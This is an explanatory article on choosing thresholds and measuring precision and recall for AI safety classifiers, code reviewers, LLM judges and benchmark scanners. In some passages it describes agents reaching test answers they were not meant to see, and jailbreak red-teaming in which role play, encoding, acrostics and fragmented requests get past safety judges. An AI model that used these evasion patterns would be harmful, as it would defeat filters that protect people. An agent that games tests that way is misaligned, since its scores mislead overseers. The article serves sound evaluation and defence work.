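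The labelled sample has to include outputs that scored below the current threshold. If a company only learns what happened to the findings it displayed, it can tell when its threshold is too low but not when it is too high.

Calibration also breaks when prevalence changes. If violations and acceptable outputs otherwise look the same as before, the odds of a violation at a given score change in proportion to the overall odds:

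new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half of the outputs are violations, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an output is a violation. In traffic where 1% of outputs are violations, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Someone who applied the cost rule to the raw score would flag far too many outputs.

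### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer that finds 90% of bugs but whose comments programmers read only half the time brings 45% of bugs to their attention, while one that finds 60% and is read 90% of the time brings 54%. The cost rule misses this effect because it treats each comment separately, whereas a false alarm can make programmers less likely to read later comments that are correct.

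Part of the improvement came from a better detector, which reduced both missed bugs and false alarms. OpenAI's earlier CriticGPT (2024), a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT, handled simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Many other tools examined only the changed lines. When GPT-5 was limited to those lines, it found many serious bugs but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole code repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further.

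By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues report how often its comments led the author to change the code:

- Inside OpenAI, authors did so after 52.7% of comments.
- For changes written by people, the figure was 53%.
- For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it was 46%. The reviewer commented on 36% of these changes.

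These shares only roughly approximate precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because the bug is trivial, or follow a wrong one because it sounds plausible, and authors often let Codex make the correction. The shares also don't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because that depends on the least certain comments and the shares are averages over all comments.

They also don't measure missed bugs, so the team tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones while using far fewer tokens than it takes to write the code. Extra computation mainly improved calibration and removed false alarms. But this test can't measure what both versions miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test set contains only known issues, and they warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

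For checkers that grade a model's code during training, they instead recommend catching as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes the checker oversensitive. This fits the cost rule because no person has to check each flag, so V is close to zero, and one undeserved penalty among many thousands does little damage. With V = 0, F = 5 and S = 100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 0.05. Such a checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess as much about what the programmer wanted.

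This argument works best for false alarms that fall at random. If a checker always flags the same harmless habit, training will remove the habit, and F is then much larger than it looks for a single flag. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that a model trained too hard against a checker may write overly cautious or stylised code, and they keep the training checker separate from the reviewer that people see.

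### When a false label spoils later work

Research pipelines can have a different reason to favour precision. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a phone can recover from a mistake. They took recordings of agents failing at tasks, located the first mistake in each, restored the phone to that moment and let other agents take over. If the first mistake is labelled wrongly, every later experiment on that recording starts from the wrong state, whereas if the detector misses a mistake, the benchmark only loses one case.

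They therefore tuned their detector for precision. It uses Gemini Flash 3.0 in two stages. The first reads ten screenshots at a time, together with the agent's actions, and flags possible mistakes. The second checks each one against what happened on the screen afterwards, and the pipeline keeps the earliest mistake that passes this check. The second stage raised precision, measured against human labels, from 87.2% to 90.8% and barely changed recall, from 51.6% to 50.8%. If that precision carried over to the 312 cases the pipeline labelled for the benchmark, about 29 of them would still start from a wrong label.

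Missing half of the mistakes may do harm, because the missed half seems to differ from the rest. Recall ranged from 38% to 70% depending on which agent had made the mistakes, and Lim and colleagues think that weaker agents make cruder errors that are easier to spot. Among the Gemini Flash failures, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 4 of the 22 that people labelled and 55 of the 72 that the pipeline labelled. Errors were sorted into types differently in the two sets, which may explain part of the gap, but a detector that finds repetition more easily than a subtle wrong turn would produce the same pattern.

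That matters for the benchmark's results, because agents recovered more often from failures in which the plan was sound and only one step had gone wrong. Misses can also produce false labels, because if the pipeline overlooks the first mistake and catches the second, it will record the second as the first. Favouring precision was still sensible here, but low recall has changed both the benchmark's size and what it measures.

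### Setting a threshold by flag rate

The cost rule requires probabilities and a weight for each kind of error, and developers of safety filters often have neither. They can instead decide how much ordinary traffic they are willing to block. For most of the systems compared in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score.

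The flag rate on ordinary conversations gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate without any labels, because hardly any of these conversations concern weapons of mass destruction and so nearly all of the flags should be false. Even if many of the flags are correct, the estimate can't be far too low, because the false-positive rate is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π, where π is the share of conversations that are violations.

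Sharma and colleagues had used a more elaborate version for the first system. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the request and reply classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could raise the false alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look sensitive. It could also flag at most 5% of single-question WildChat conversations.

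On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, that system refused about 19 more (0.38% of the sample) than the model did without classifiers. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded its results without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

Most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% must come from changes other than the new design. The two systems worked from different written rules and saw different traffic, and when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Their intermediate systems refused 0.038% and 0.036%, even less than the final one. A threshold set to flag 0.1% of one collection of conversations can therefore produce a half or a third of that rate on other traffic.

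A flag rate doesn't measure precision or recall. Precision is unknown here because nobody labelled the flagged conversations. If 0.001% of conversations were real violations and the system caught all of them, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean a precision of 2%. If the real share were 0.03%, precision could be 60%. A classifier that flags conversations at random can have the same flag rate as one that catches violations, which is why the developers also tested their systems with attacks.

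An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of false flags for a few users. Sharma and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those from GPQA, which asks much harder, specialised questions. On real users' chemistry questions, it blocked 3.4% that the model itself would have answered. A chemist could therefore find the system nearly unusable while most people never notice it. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness to jailbreaks, which suggests that the smaller ones had learned too little chemistry to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

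### Cascades

A cascade screens everything with a sensitive detector that uses little compute, then passes anything suspicious to a stricter, more compute-intensive detector for the final decision. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the first detector's threshold can be very low.

In one of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues used a first stage about a third as large and expensive to run as the second. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange it checks, the first stage costs about 0.33 per exchange and the second adds 0.1 on average. The first stage then accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share they report. The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier, although a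 newer model and other engineering changes in the second stage had already cut the cost threefold.

The price is recall. A strict cascade flags a violation only if both stages do, so its recall can't exceed that of either stage. With recalls of r₁ and r₂,

r₁ + r₂ − 1 ≤ recall of the cascade ≤ min(r₁, r₂)

If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second catches 80%, the cascade catches between 75% and 80%. It catches 76% if the two stages make their mistakes independently, and it reaches 80% only if the second stage misses everything the first one misses. Likewise, if the second stage alone would flag 0.1% of acceptable outputs, the cascade can flag at most 0.1% of them. Lowering the second stage's threshold can recover violations that reached that stage, but not those the first stage missed.

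The final system is a partial exception because it runs the probe first and then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. A high probe score can push a doubtful case over the flagging threshold, so the classifier's own recall no longer limits the system's recall, though the probe's escalation threshold still does. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 went to the classifier and 50 were flagged.

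Attack tests give some evidence that these savings did not reduce recall much. Paid attackers found five serious failures of the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. They found one failure of the final system in 198,000 attempts. But even at the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than four failures, so finding only one is weak evidence that the final system is the most robust. Experts outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks of the two-stage system that worked across the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

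### Operating points of ready-made judges

Developers who use someone else's detector usually inherit its threshold. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges the Judges?* how much these thresholds differ. They wrote 538 risky questions and statements in Chinese, disguised them in 21 ways, such as role play or encoding, and collected answers from four language models. Seven safety judges then assessed the roughly 35,000 answers to the disguised requests. About 20% of these answers were unsafe.

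| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 65% |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 57% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle category counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 63% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 60% |
| Qwen3Guard, middle category counted as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 56% |

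Most of the table shows the usual trade-off between recall and false alarms. WildGuard, for example, has the fewest false alarms and the lowest recall. But some judges simply did worse than others on this test. MD-Judge has higher recall and fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 4, and a difference in threshold alone can't explain that. PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones. On some role-play requests it flagged nearly every safe answer, perhaps because it reacted to the request rather than the answer.

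Qwen3Guard sorts answers into three categories, so its users have to decide whether to count the middle one as unsafe. Doing so raised recall from 45% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 7% to 15%. That added roughly 1,040 correct flags and 2,270 false ones, so about 31% of the added flags were correct. This is enough to justify them at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5. At a prevalence of 1%, fewer than 2% of the added flags would be correct, which is too few for either threshold.

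Several features of the benchmark affect how far its figures apply elsewhere. All of its safe answers are replies to risky requests, so the false-positive rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Language models supplied most of the reference labels, and three experts inspected samples, mainly cases where the models disagreed. Some apparent misses are disagreements about policy. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe. When a model translated a French sentence that praised smoking and dismissed its dangers, YuFeng-XGuard called the answer safe, which would be correct under a policy that permits plain translation.

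A single pair of figures also averages over different kinds of request, and at the same threshold a judge can be too lenient for one kind and too strict for another. Some requests asked for an acrostic, a text in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. When a model wrote an acrostic with a harmful message, no judge caught more than 14% of the cases. When requests came in fragments that the model had to reassemble, the typical judge wrongly flagged 42% of the safe answers.

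### Moving the threshold with words

An LLM judge that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but the wording of its instructions acts as one. For example, developers can ask OpenAI's code reviewer for only the most critical and certain problems, or for as many findings as possible.

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) found in *ArtifactLens* that automatically written instructions tend to push judge models in one direction. Their detector uses general models that accept images and text to find anatomical errors in AI-generated pictures of people, such as a deformed hand or an extra leg. The team had a language model propose many versions of the instructions, tested them on labelled images, and fed the results back for another round.

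Burgess and colleagues used another language model to sort the proposed instructions. It classed 96% as cautious, meaning that they told the judge to flag an image only if it was confident, and none as favouring recall. The researchers then added a random confidence level between 0 and 100% to each request for an instruction, so that some instructions would tell the judge to flag an image at 20% confidence and others at 80%. With these hints, 74% of the instructions favoured recall, and the average F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.780. Just asking for a mix of cautious and sensitive instructions did not work. The gain varies between the paper's comparisons, and in one, a model did slightly better without the hints.

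The models needed more than a plain instruction to reach high recall. With only that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 82% and a recall of 44%, and GPT-4o had a recall of 14%. The complete ArtifactLens system also shows the judge labelled examples and uses a separate judge for each body part. In that system, Gemini's precision was 76% and its recall was 91%.

But flagging freely scores well on the test sets because, according to the paper, between 65% and 71% of their images contain an error. A detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 0.81, almost the same as the 0.817 of the best ArtifactLens system. The averages also imply that this system flagged roughly 60% of the flawless images, compared with about 20% for the plain instruction. The experiment shows that wording can move a judge's operating point a long way, but it doesn't show that instructions favouring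 recall are generally better. The best direction depends on prevalence and on how much harm false alarms and missed errors each do.

Confidence levels in a judge's instructions correspond only loosely to probabilities. A judge instructed to flag anything it rates as at least 30% likely to be a violation may be right in 10% of its flags or in 70%. Measuring the actual rate requires labeling some of the flags, as with any other score.

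### When recall should come first

The cost rule favours recall when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The usual example is help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If S is 100,000 instead of 100, and V and F stay at 10 and 20, the threshold falls to about 0.0003. A detector should then flag an output that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a violation, and almost all of its flags may be false.

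The case for high recall is stronger when attackers keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Even 99% recall therefore offers little protection against a determined person, unless earlier flags lead someone to close the account.

Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that put recall first. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, no submitted jailbreak got useful answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product. An improved version under the same written rules refused about 1.7% and let fewer recorded attacks through. Its robustness is less certain because attackers had not worked against it directly, but many of the prototype's refusals evidently came from its weaker detector and were not necessary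 for high recall.

F also depends on what happens after a flag. It is large if the system refuses to answer, and tiny if the exchange goes to a second detector. A developer can therefore put recall first in the early stage of a cascade and still refuse few legitimate requests. But the later stage must separate true flags from false ones, and if it can't, someone has to choose between refusing harmless requests and answering dangerous ones.

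A single missed reply does not always lead to catastrophe, even in this field. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model of a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. Without safeguards, a novice helped by the model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With safeguards, they assume that the novice gets full details for 60% of the steps and half the details for the other 40%, where the chance of success falls to 50%. The average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over 50 steps, the safeguards reduce the chance of completing the project by a factor of tens of thousands, even though they never withhold an answer completely.

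On this view, the filter mainly has to stop jailbreaks that work reliably across a whole subject, and some isolated misses are acceptable. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration and acknowledge that real steps are not independent and that people can recover from bad information by asking again. The model also doesn't apply when a single answer can do the harm, as when a person in crisis asks about a lethal dose.

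## How is recall measured when no one has a full list of violations?

To measure precision, evaluators read a sample of flagged outputs and count the real violations. If 160 of 200 flags are right, precision is 80%, give or take about 6 points. Recall also depends on the violations the detector missed, which are among the outputs it did not flag. When violations are rare, evaluators may have to read hundreds of those outputs to find one missed violation.

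The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automatic moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. They built a simple filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its precision was 58% and its recall 33%. They could calculate the recall because people had already labelled every comment for toxicity. A developer who has just collected 100,000 outputs from a model has no such labels and must find another way to estimate how many violations the detector missed.

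### Reading everything

The most direct method is to have people read every output in a set without seeing the detector's verdicts, then compare their judgments with those verdicts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* while developing "scanners", which are LLM judges that read transcripts of AI agents taking tests. The scanners look for flaws that make a test result unreliable, so a violation here is often a fault in the test rather than in the agent's behaviour. For example, the agent may be able to find the answer in a file it was not meant to open.

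Reviewers labelled 298 development transcripts for that flaw and found 32 cases. A scanner based on GPT-5.4 had caught 17 of them, a recall of 53%. The 95% range was still wide, from 39% to 69%, because only the 32 cases count towards recall.

People also can't read the longest transcripts in full. Mohl and colleagues cite agent tests that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. Reviewers overlook violations too. A violation that both the reviewer and the detector overlook is never counted as a miss, and one that only the detector notices is counted as a false alarm.

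### Sampling the unflagged outputs

Evaluators can instead read a random sample of what the detector passed. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and people who read all the flags confirm 800. They then read 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find four violations:

misses ≈ 99,000 × 4 / 2,000 = 198

recall ≈ 800 / (800 + 198) = 80%

An estimate based on only four violations is imprecise. The standard binomial calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.055% to 0.51% for the true share of violations among the unflagged outputs. That means between 54 and 506 missed violations, so the range for recall is roughly 61% to 94%.

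Finding no violations in a sample of unflagged outputs would not show that recall is 100%. If a share p of the unflagged outputs are violations, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 0.15% here. The detector could still have missed about 150 violations, and recall could be as low as 84%.

The sample needed grows quickly as misses become rarer. To estimate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, evaluators need about

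n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

labels. In the experiment with news comments, 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic, which gives about 2,250 labels. At the 0.2% of the invented example, the formula gives about 48,000 for a large collection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers with few labels, accordingly considers plain random sampling impractical for recall when violations are rare.

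Small labelling mistakes also matter more than usual. If the readers wrongly mark one acceptable output in 1,000 as a violation, this adds about 99 false misses to the estimate, half as many as the real ones. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

A random sample can reveal any kind of violation the reader recognises, including kinds that nobody listed, but it can easily miss a rare kind. If 20 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs share some unusual fault, the chance that a sample of 2,000 includes at least one of them is only about one in three.

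### Reading more where misses are likely

Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate of the number of misses from the same number of labels. A separate classifier scores the unflagged outputs, evaluators group them by score, and people label a random sample from each group. Suppose the 9,000 most suspicious outputs contain 162 of the 198 misses and the other 90,000 contain 36. If people label 1,000 outputs from each group, they will find an average of 18 misses in the suspicious group and 0.4 in the other. Each miss found counts as 9 misses in the estimate if it came from the suspicious group and 90 if it came from the other. The standard error of the estimate is 68, compared with 99 for a plain random sample of 2,000. Doubling the size of the plain sample would reduce the error by about the same amount.

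In simulations on the news comments, Wei and colleagues found that the best version of this method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. They recommend making the groups equal in size, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and then using the remaining labels where the pilot results vary most. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still decide what counts as a violation.

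However, violations of a kind the classifier doesn't recognise will mostly end up in the large, unsuspicious group, where the estimate is least reliable. In the example, the readers would find no violations in that group about two times in three, and finding just one would add 90 misses to the estimate.

Mohl and colleagues used stratified sampling for the final test of their scanners, grouping transcripts partly by whether the scanners had flagged them. They first froze the scanners and ran them on transcripts not used in development. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts. The reviewers made 742 judgments on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more counted as a violation. To correct for the oversampling of flagged transcripts, the team weighted each judgment by the number of transcripts in its group divided by the number reviewed in that group.

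Reviewers confirmed 20 cases in which a test did not make clear what form the answer should take. The GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged 14 of them, an unweighted recall of 70%. Weighting lowered the recall to 25%, because the six misses stood for many more transcripts that nobody had read.

The table gives the weighted recall for each flaw, with 95% ranges in brackets. In the last column, a transcript counts as flagged if either scanner flagged it.

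| Flaw | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 62 | 70% (58–84) | 42% (33–53) | 75% (63–88) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51) | 45% (27–70) | 61% (40–89) |
| Agent could pass by guessing | 19 | 93% (80–100) | 44% (29–64) | 93% (79–100) |
| A tool failed | 10 | 74% (42–100) | 17% (0–46) | 78% (45–100) |

The precision of the GPT-5.4 scanner ranged from 16% for failed tools to 62% for guessing. Many of its false flags for failed tools came from one benchmark where setting up the software is part of the task, and the scanner counted the agent's difficulties as a fault.

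The ranges are wide because Mohl and colleagues confirmed fewer than 100 cases of each of the four flaws. They calculate that evaluators need about 100 confirmed violations to measure a recall of 50% to within 10 percentage points, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a violation.

The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while they labelled the test transcripts, which they could not do during development. A persuasive explanation may lead a reviewer to confirm a false flag, and a verdict of "no violation" may lead a reviewer to skim the transcript and overlook a violation. Both mistakes raise measured recall, because the first counts a false flag as a detected violation and the second leaves a missed violation out of the count. The reviewers rejected most of the GPT-5.4 scanner's flags for three of the four flaws, so they did not simply defer to the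 scanners. Seeing the output also helped them, because some of the flaws were hard or impossible to spot alone.

Comparing the two stages doesn't show how large the effect was, because they also used different tasks and partly different benchmarks. For access to answers, the GPT-5.4 scanner's recall rose from 53% in development to 70% in the test, while the Sonnet scanner's fell from 47% to 42%. A cleaner check would have some reviewers label a random part of the test set without seeing the scanners' output.

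### How many clean transcripts are enough?

Sometimes evaluators only want to know whether violations are rare enough to ignore. According to Mohl and colleagues, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a violation after people check about 75 transcripts, or a scanner checks about 120, without finding one.

Both numbers follow from the formula for finding nothing, with one addition. If a share p of transcripts contain a violation and the reader notices a share s of those, each transcript has a probability of ps of producing a find. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − ps)ⁿ, and it is at most 5% when

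n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps)

The team assumed that people notice 80% of violations and scanners 50%. With p = 0.05, the formula gives 74 transcripts for people and 119 for scanners. The formula also requires that someone check every flag, so that false alarms don't count as finds.

Measured recall was below 50% in five of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw that Mohl and colleagues tested, although they describe 50% as a conservative assumption. The formula requires 239 transcripts at a recall of 25% and 351 at 17%. If the reader cannot recognise a flaw at all, recall (s) is zero and no number of clean transcripts is enough.

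### Overlap between detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The same method, called capture–recapture, works with two detectors. If the first finds n₁ real violations, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose detector A finds 800 violations, detector B finds 600, and 480 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 1,000, so A's estimated recall is 80%. Dividing 480 by 600 gives the same figure, because the method treats B's finds as a sample of all violations and measures the share that A also caught. The estimate doesn't require anyone to read outputs that neither detector flagged.

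For small counts, statisticians prefer a version by Chapman, which corrects most of the bias:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the overlap between two automatic searches of 2,000 prediction markets to estimate how many markets both missed. A keyword search flagged 49 markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 50 × 57 / 31 − 1, or about 91, with a 95% range of 78 to 104. The searches found 75 markets between them, which leaves about 16 that both missed.

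Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read a program. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on tracing links within a computer-checked proof, recounts this history and explains that false finds inflate the estimate, because a false find adds to one detector's list but rarely to the overlap. If the evaluators in the example used all 1,000 of A's flags instead of the 800 confirmed ones, the estimated total would rise from 1,000 to 1,250. People therefore have to check the flags before estimating the total.

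A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that A is equally likely to catch a violation whether or not B caught it. But the same violations are easy for most detectors to catch. Suppose neither detector can recognise 150 of the 1,000 violations, which are all of one kind, and the two make independent mistakes on the other 850. A finds 800 of those, B finds 600, and about 565 appear in both lists. Because the 150 violations don't affect any of these three counts, the formula gives a total of 850 and a recall of 94% for A, whose true recall is 80%.

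Detectors based on language models are especially likely to break the assumption of independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges shared so many errors that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that the method can fail with little warning. The study estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of several incomplete logs. In simulations where the logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the sources could not detect, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. With three or more sources, researchers can model some of the dependence between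 them, but they always have to make at least one assumption that they cannot test with the data.

The method did much better in a live system with a well-chosen third source. Two of the sources were telemetry logs, which record actions as they happen, and the third was a record of the system's final state. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs with all three sources, but in only 10 with the two logs alone. For detectors of violations, this suggests comparing sources that fail for different reasons, such as an LLM judge and user complaints, instead of two judges with similar training. Even then, the interval may not be very informative. Theodoro mentions an earlier attempt to count labelling errors with LLM judges, in which the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

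### Known errors

Another approach starts with violations that people have already confirmed, so evaluators don't need to search for misses. They collect these violations from past incidents, user reports or earlier detectors, run the new detector on them and count how many it flags. OpenAI tested its code reviewer this way, using only known bugs.

Recall measured on known errors can be far too high, because errors already found tend to be easier to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, of which earlier tools found 600. A new reviewer catches 95% of those 600 but only 20% of the other 400. Measured recall is 95%, but true recall is 65%. The gap will probably be larger if the new reviewer resembles those earlier tools.

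### Planted errors

Evaluators can also insert errors themselves, so they know where each one is. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used planted errors to test a GPT-5-based checker that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries. One language model lists possible mistakes, and a second rechecks each one and removes false alarms. The checker examines research papers rather than model outputs, but the problem of measuring recall is the same.

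To measure precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They read all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Most false alarms came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root from a correct formula, and the checker flagged the formula as wrong.

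For recall, they took five papers that members of the team had co-written and made three copies of each. They planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in total, and ran the checker three times on each copy. On average it found 60% of the planted mistakes:

| Type of mistake | Recall |
|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 67% |
| Table or figure | 62% |
| Text | 56% |
| Cross-reference | 54% |

With 90 mistakes, the overall figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and probably by more, because all 90 are in five papers. GPT-5 may also have been trained on the original papers, which could make a planted change easier to detect than a mistake already in the paper.

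The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this count is conservative because the checker misses so many mistakes, but that is true only if its recall on natural mistakes is lower than its precision. If the checker caught 90% of natural mistakes, its false alarms would outnumber its misses and the count would be too high.

Planted errors can also flatter a detector that flags almost everything. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, guards against this by testing each faulty case together with its correct original. The study began with 193 correct records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a medical records system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of eight possible types, such as the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six LLM judges assessed the originals and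 the copies separately. The score for each judge is

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ counts the pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and b₀₁ counts those in which it flagged only the original. A judge that flags everything gets a score of zero.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty ones. Measured by recall alone, they caught more than half of the errors, but Δ was close to zero. Most of the errors could not be detected from the final answer, since a skipped laboratory test, for instance, leaves it unchanged. When the judges saw the complete record of the agent's actions and the system's replies, Δ rose to about 0.75.

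The pairing removes false credit, but it can't make the planted errors realistic. Every wrong dose in the study was ten times too high or too low, so the results are weak evidence of recall for doses that are only 30% too high. Mohl and colleagues had a related problem when they planted violations to develop their scanners. They gave agents access to the correct solution, but the agents often did the task honestly anyway, so the transcripts showed no clear violation. When the team instructed agents to reveal that they had the solution, the scanners almost always flagged it, but real cases are rarely so obvious. The team used planted violations only in development, not in its reported results.

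Recall measured on planted or known errors applies only to the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant or had already noticed. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design and planted no errors of that kind, so it could fail to flag a paper whose experiment cannot support its conclusion, and its measured recall would still be 60%.

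## Why do precise detectors miss errors that nobody listed in advance?

A detector's overall recall is an average of two figures that can be far apart. One is its recall on listed errors, the kinds of violation that its rules, labels or training examples describe. The other is its recall on unlisted errors, which none of them describe. If a share w of all violations are of listed kinds, then

recall = w · r_listed + (1 − w) · r_unlisted

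Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs with 1,000 violations, 700 of listed kinds and 300 of unlisted kinds. The table shows one detector at two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listed errors caught | 630 of 700 (90%) | 679 of 700 (97%) |
| Unlisted errors caught | 15 of 300 (5%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| False flags | 99 | 990 |
| Precision | 87% | 42% |
| Overall recall | 64.5% | 72% |

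Evaluators who build their test set from the listed kinds of error will measure a recall of 90% at the strict threshold, and they can't tell from the precision that the true recall is 64.5%.

Loosening the threshold adds 970 flags, and only 30 of them are unlisted errors. The threshold applies to scores, and an unlisted error may score no higher than a typical acceptable output. If the two scored alike, the detector would flag both at the same rate, so catching half of the unlisted errors would mean flagging half of the acceptable outputs too. The detector in the table does better, since it catches 5% of unlisted errors, fifty times its false-positive rate of 0.1%.

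Recall on unlisted errors can be low for several reasons, and a single detector may suffer from all of them.

### No rule fits the error

Unlike a string match, an LLM judge could object to anything, but a rubric restricts it to the questions someone wrote. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in medicine. The team had a language model answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had another model insert one error into a copy of each answer. The errors came from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, which they chose without regard to the rubrics. A grader then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

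On HealthBench, whose rubrics clinicians wrote, the faulty version got the same score as the other version in 58% of pairs and a higher score in another 11%. The two versions tied in 77% of pairs on LiveMedBench and in 89% on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question.

The HealthBench rubrics often missed serious errors. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the pairs unanimously rated both wrong doses and advice to delay urgent care as errors that would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubrics marked down the faulty answer in 73% of the pairs with advice to delay and in only 20% of those with a wrong dose. A rubric writer can foresee that an answer about chest pain must send the patient to a doctor, but can't foresee every number that might be wrong.

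When Farrow and colleagues tried two other graders on HealthBench, ties remained the most common result, so the rubrics seem to be a bigger limit than the grader. The measurement is imperfect because the original answers may contain their own errors, and in about a fifth of their ratings, clinicians judged that the inserted error would not change care.

### The training data lack it

For a trained classifier, an unlisted error is one missing from its training examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the two threats that most often get past a guardrail run by the security company Sangfor are new jailbreak techniques and harm categories that the training data lacked. It adds that requests in a missing category tend to use ordinary wording, so filters that look for strange text miss them too.

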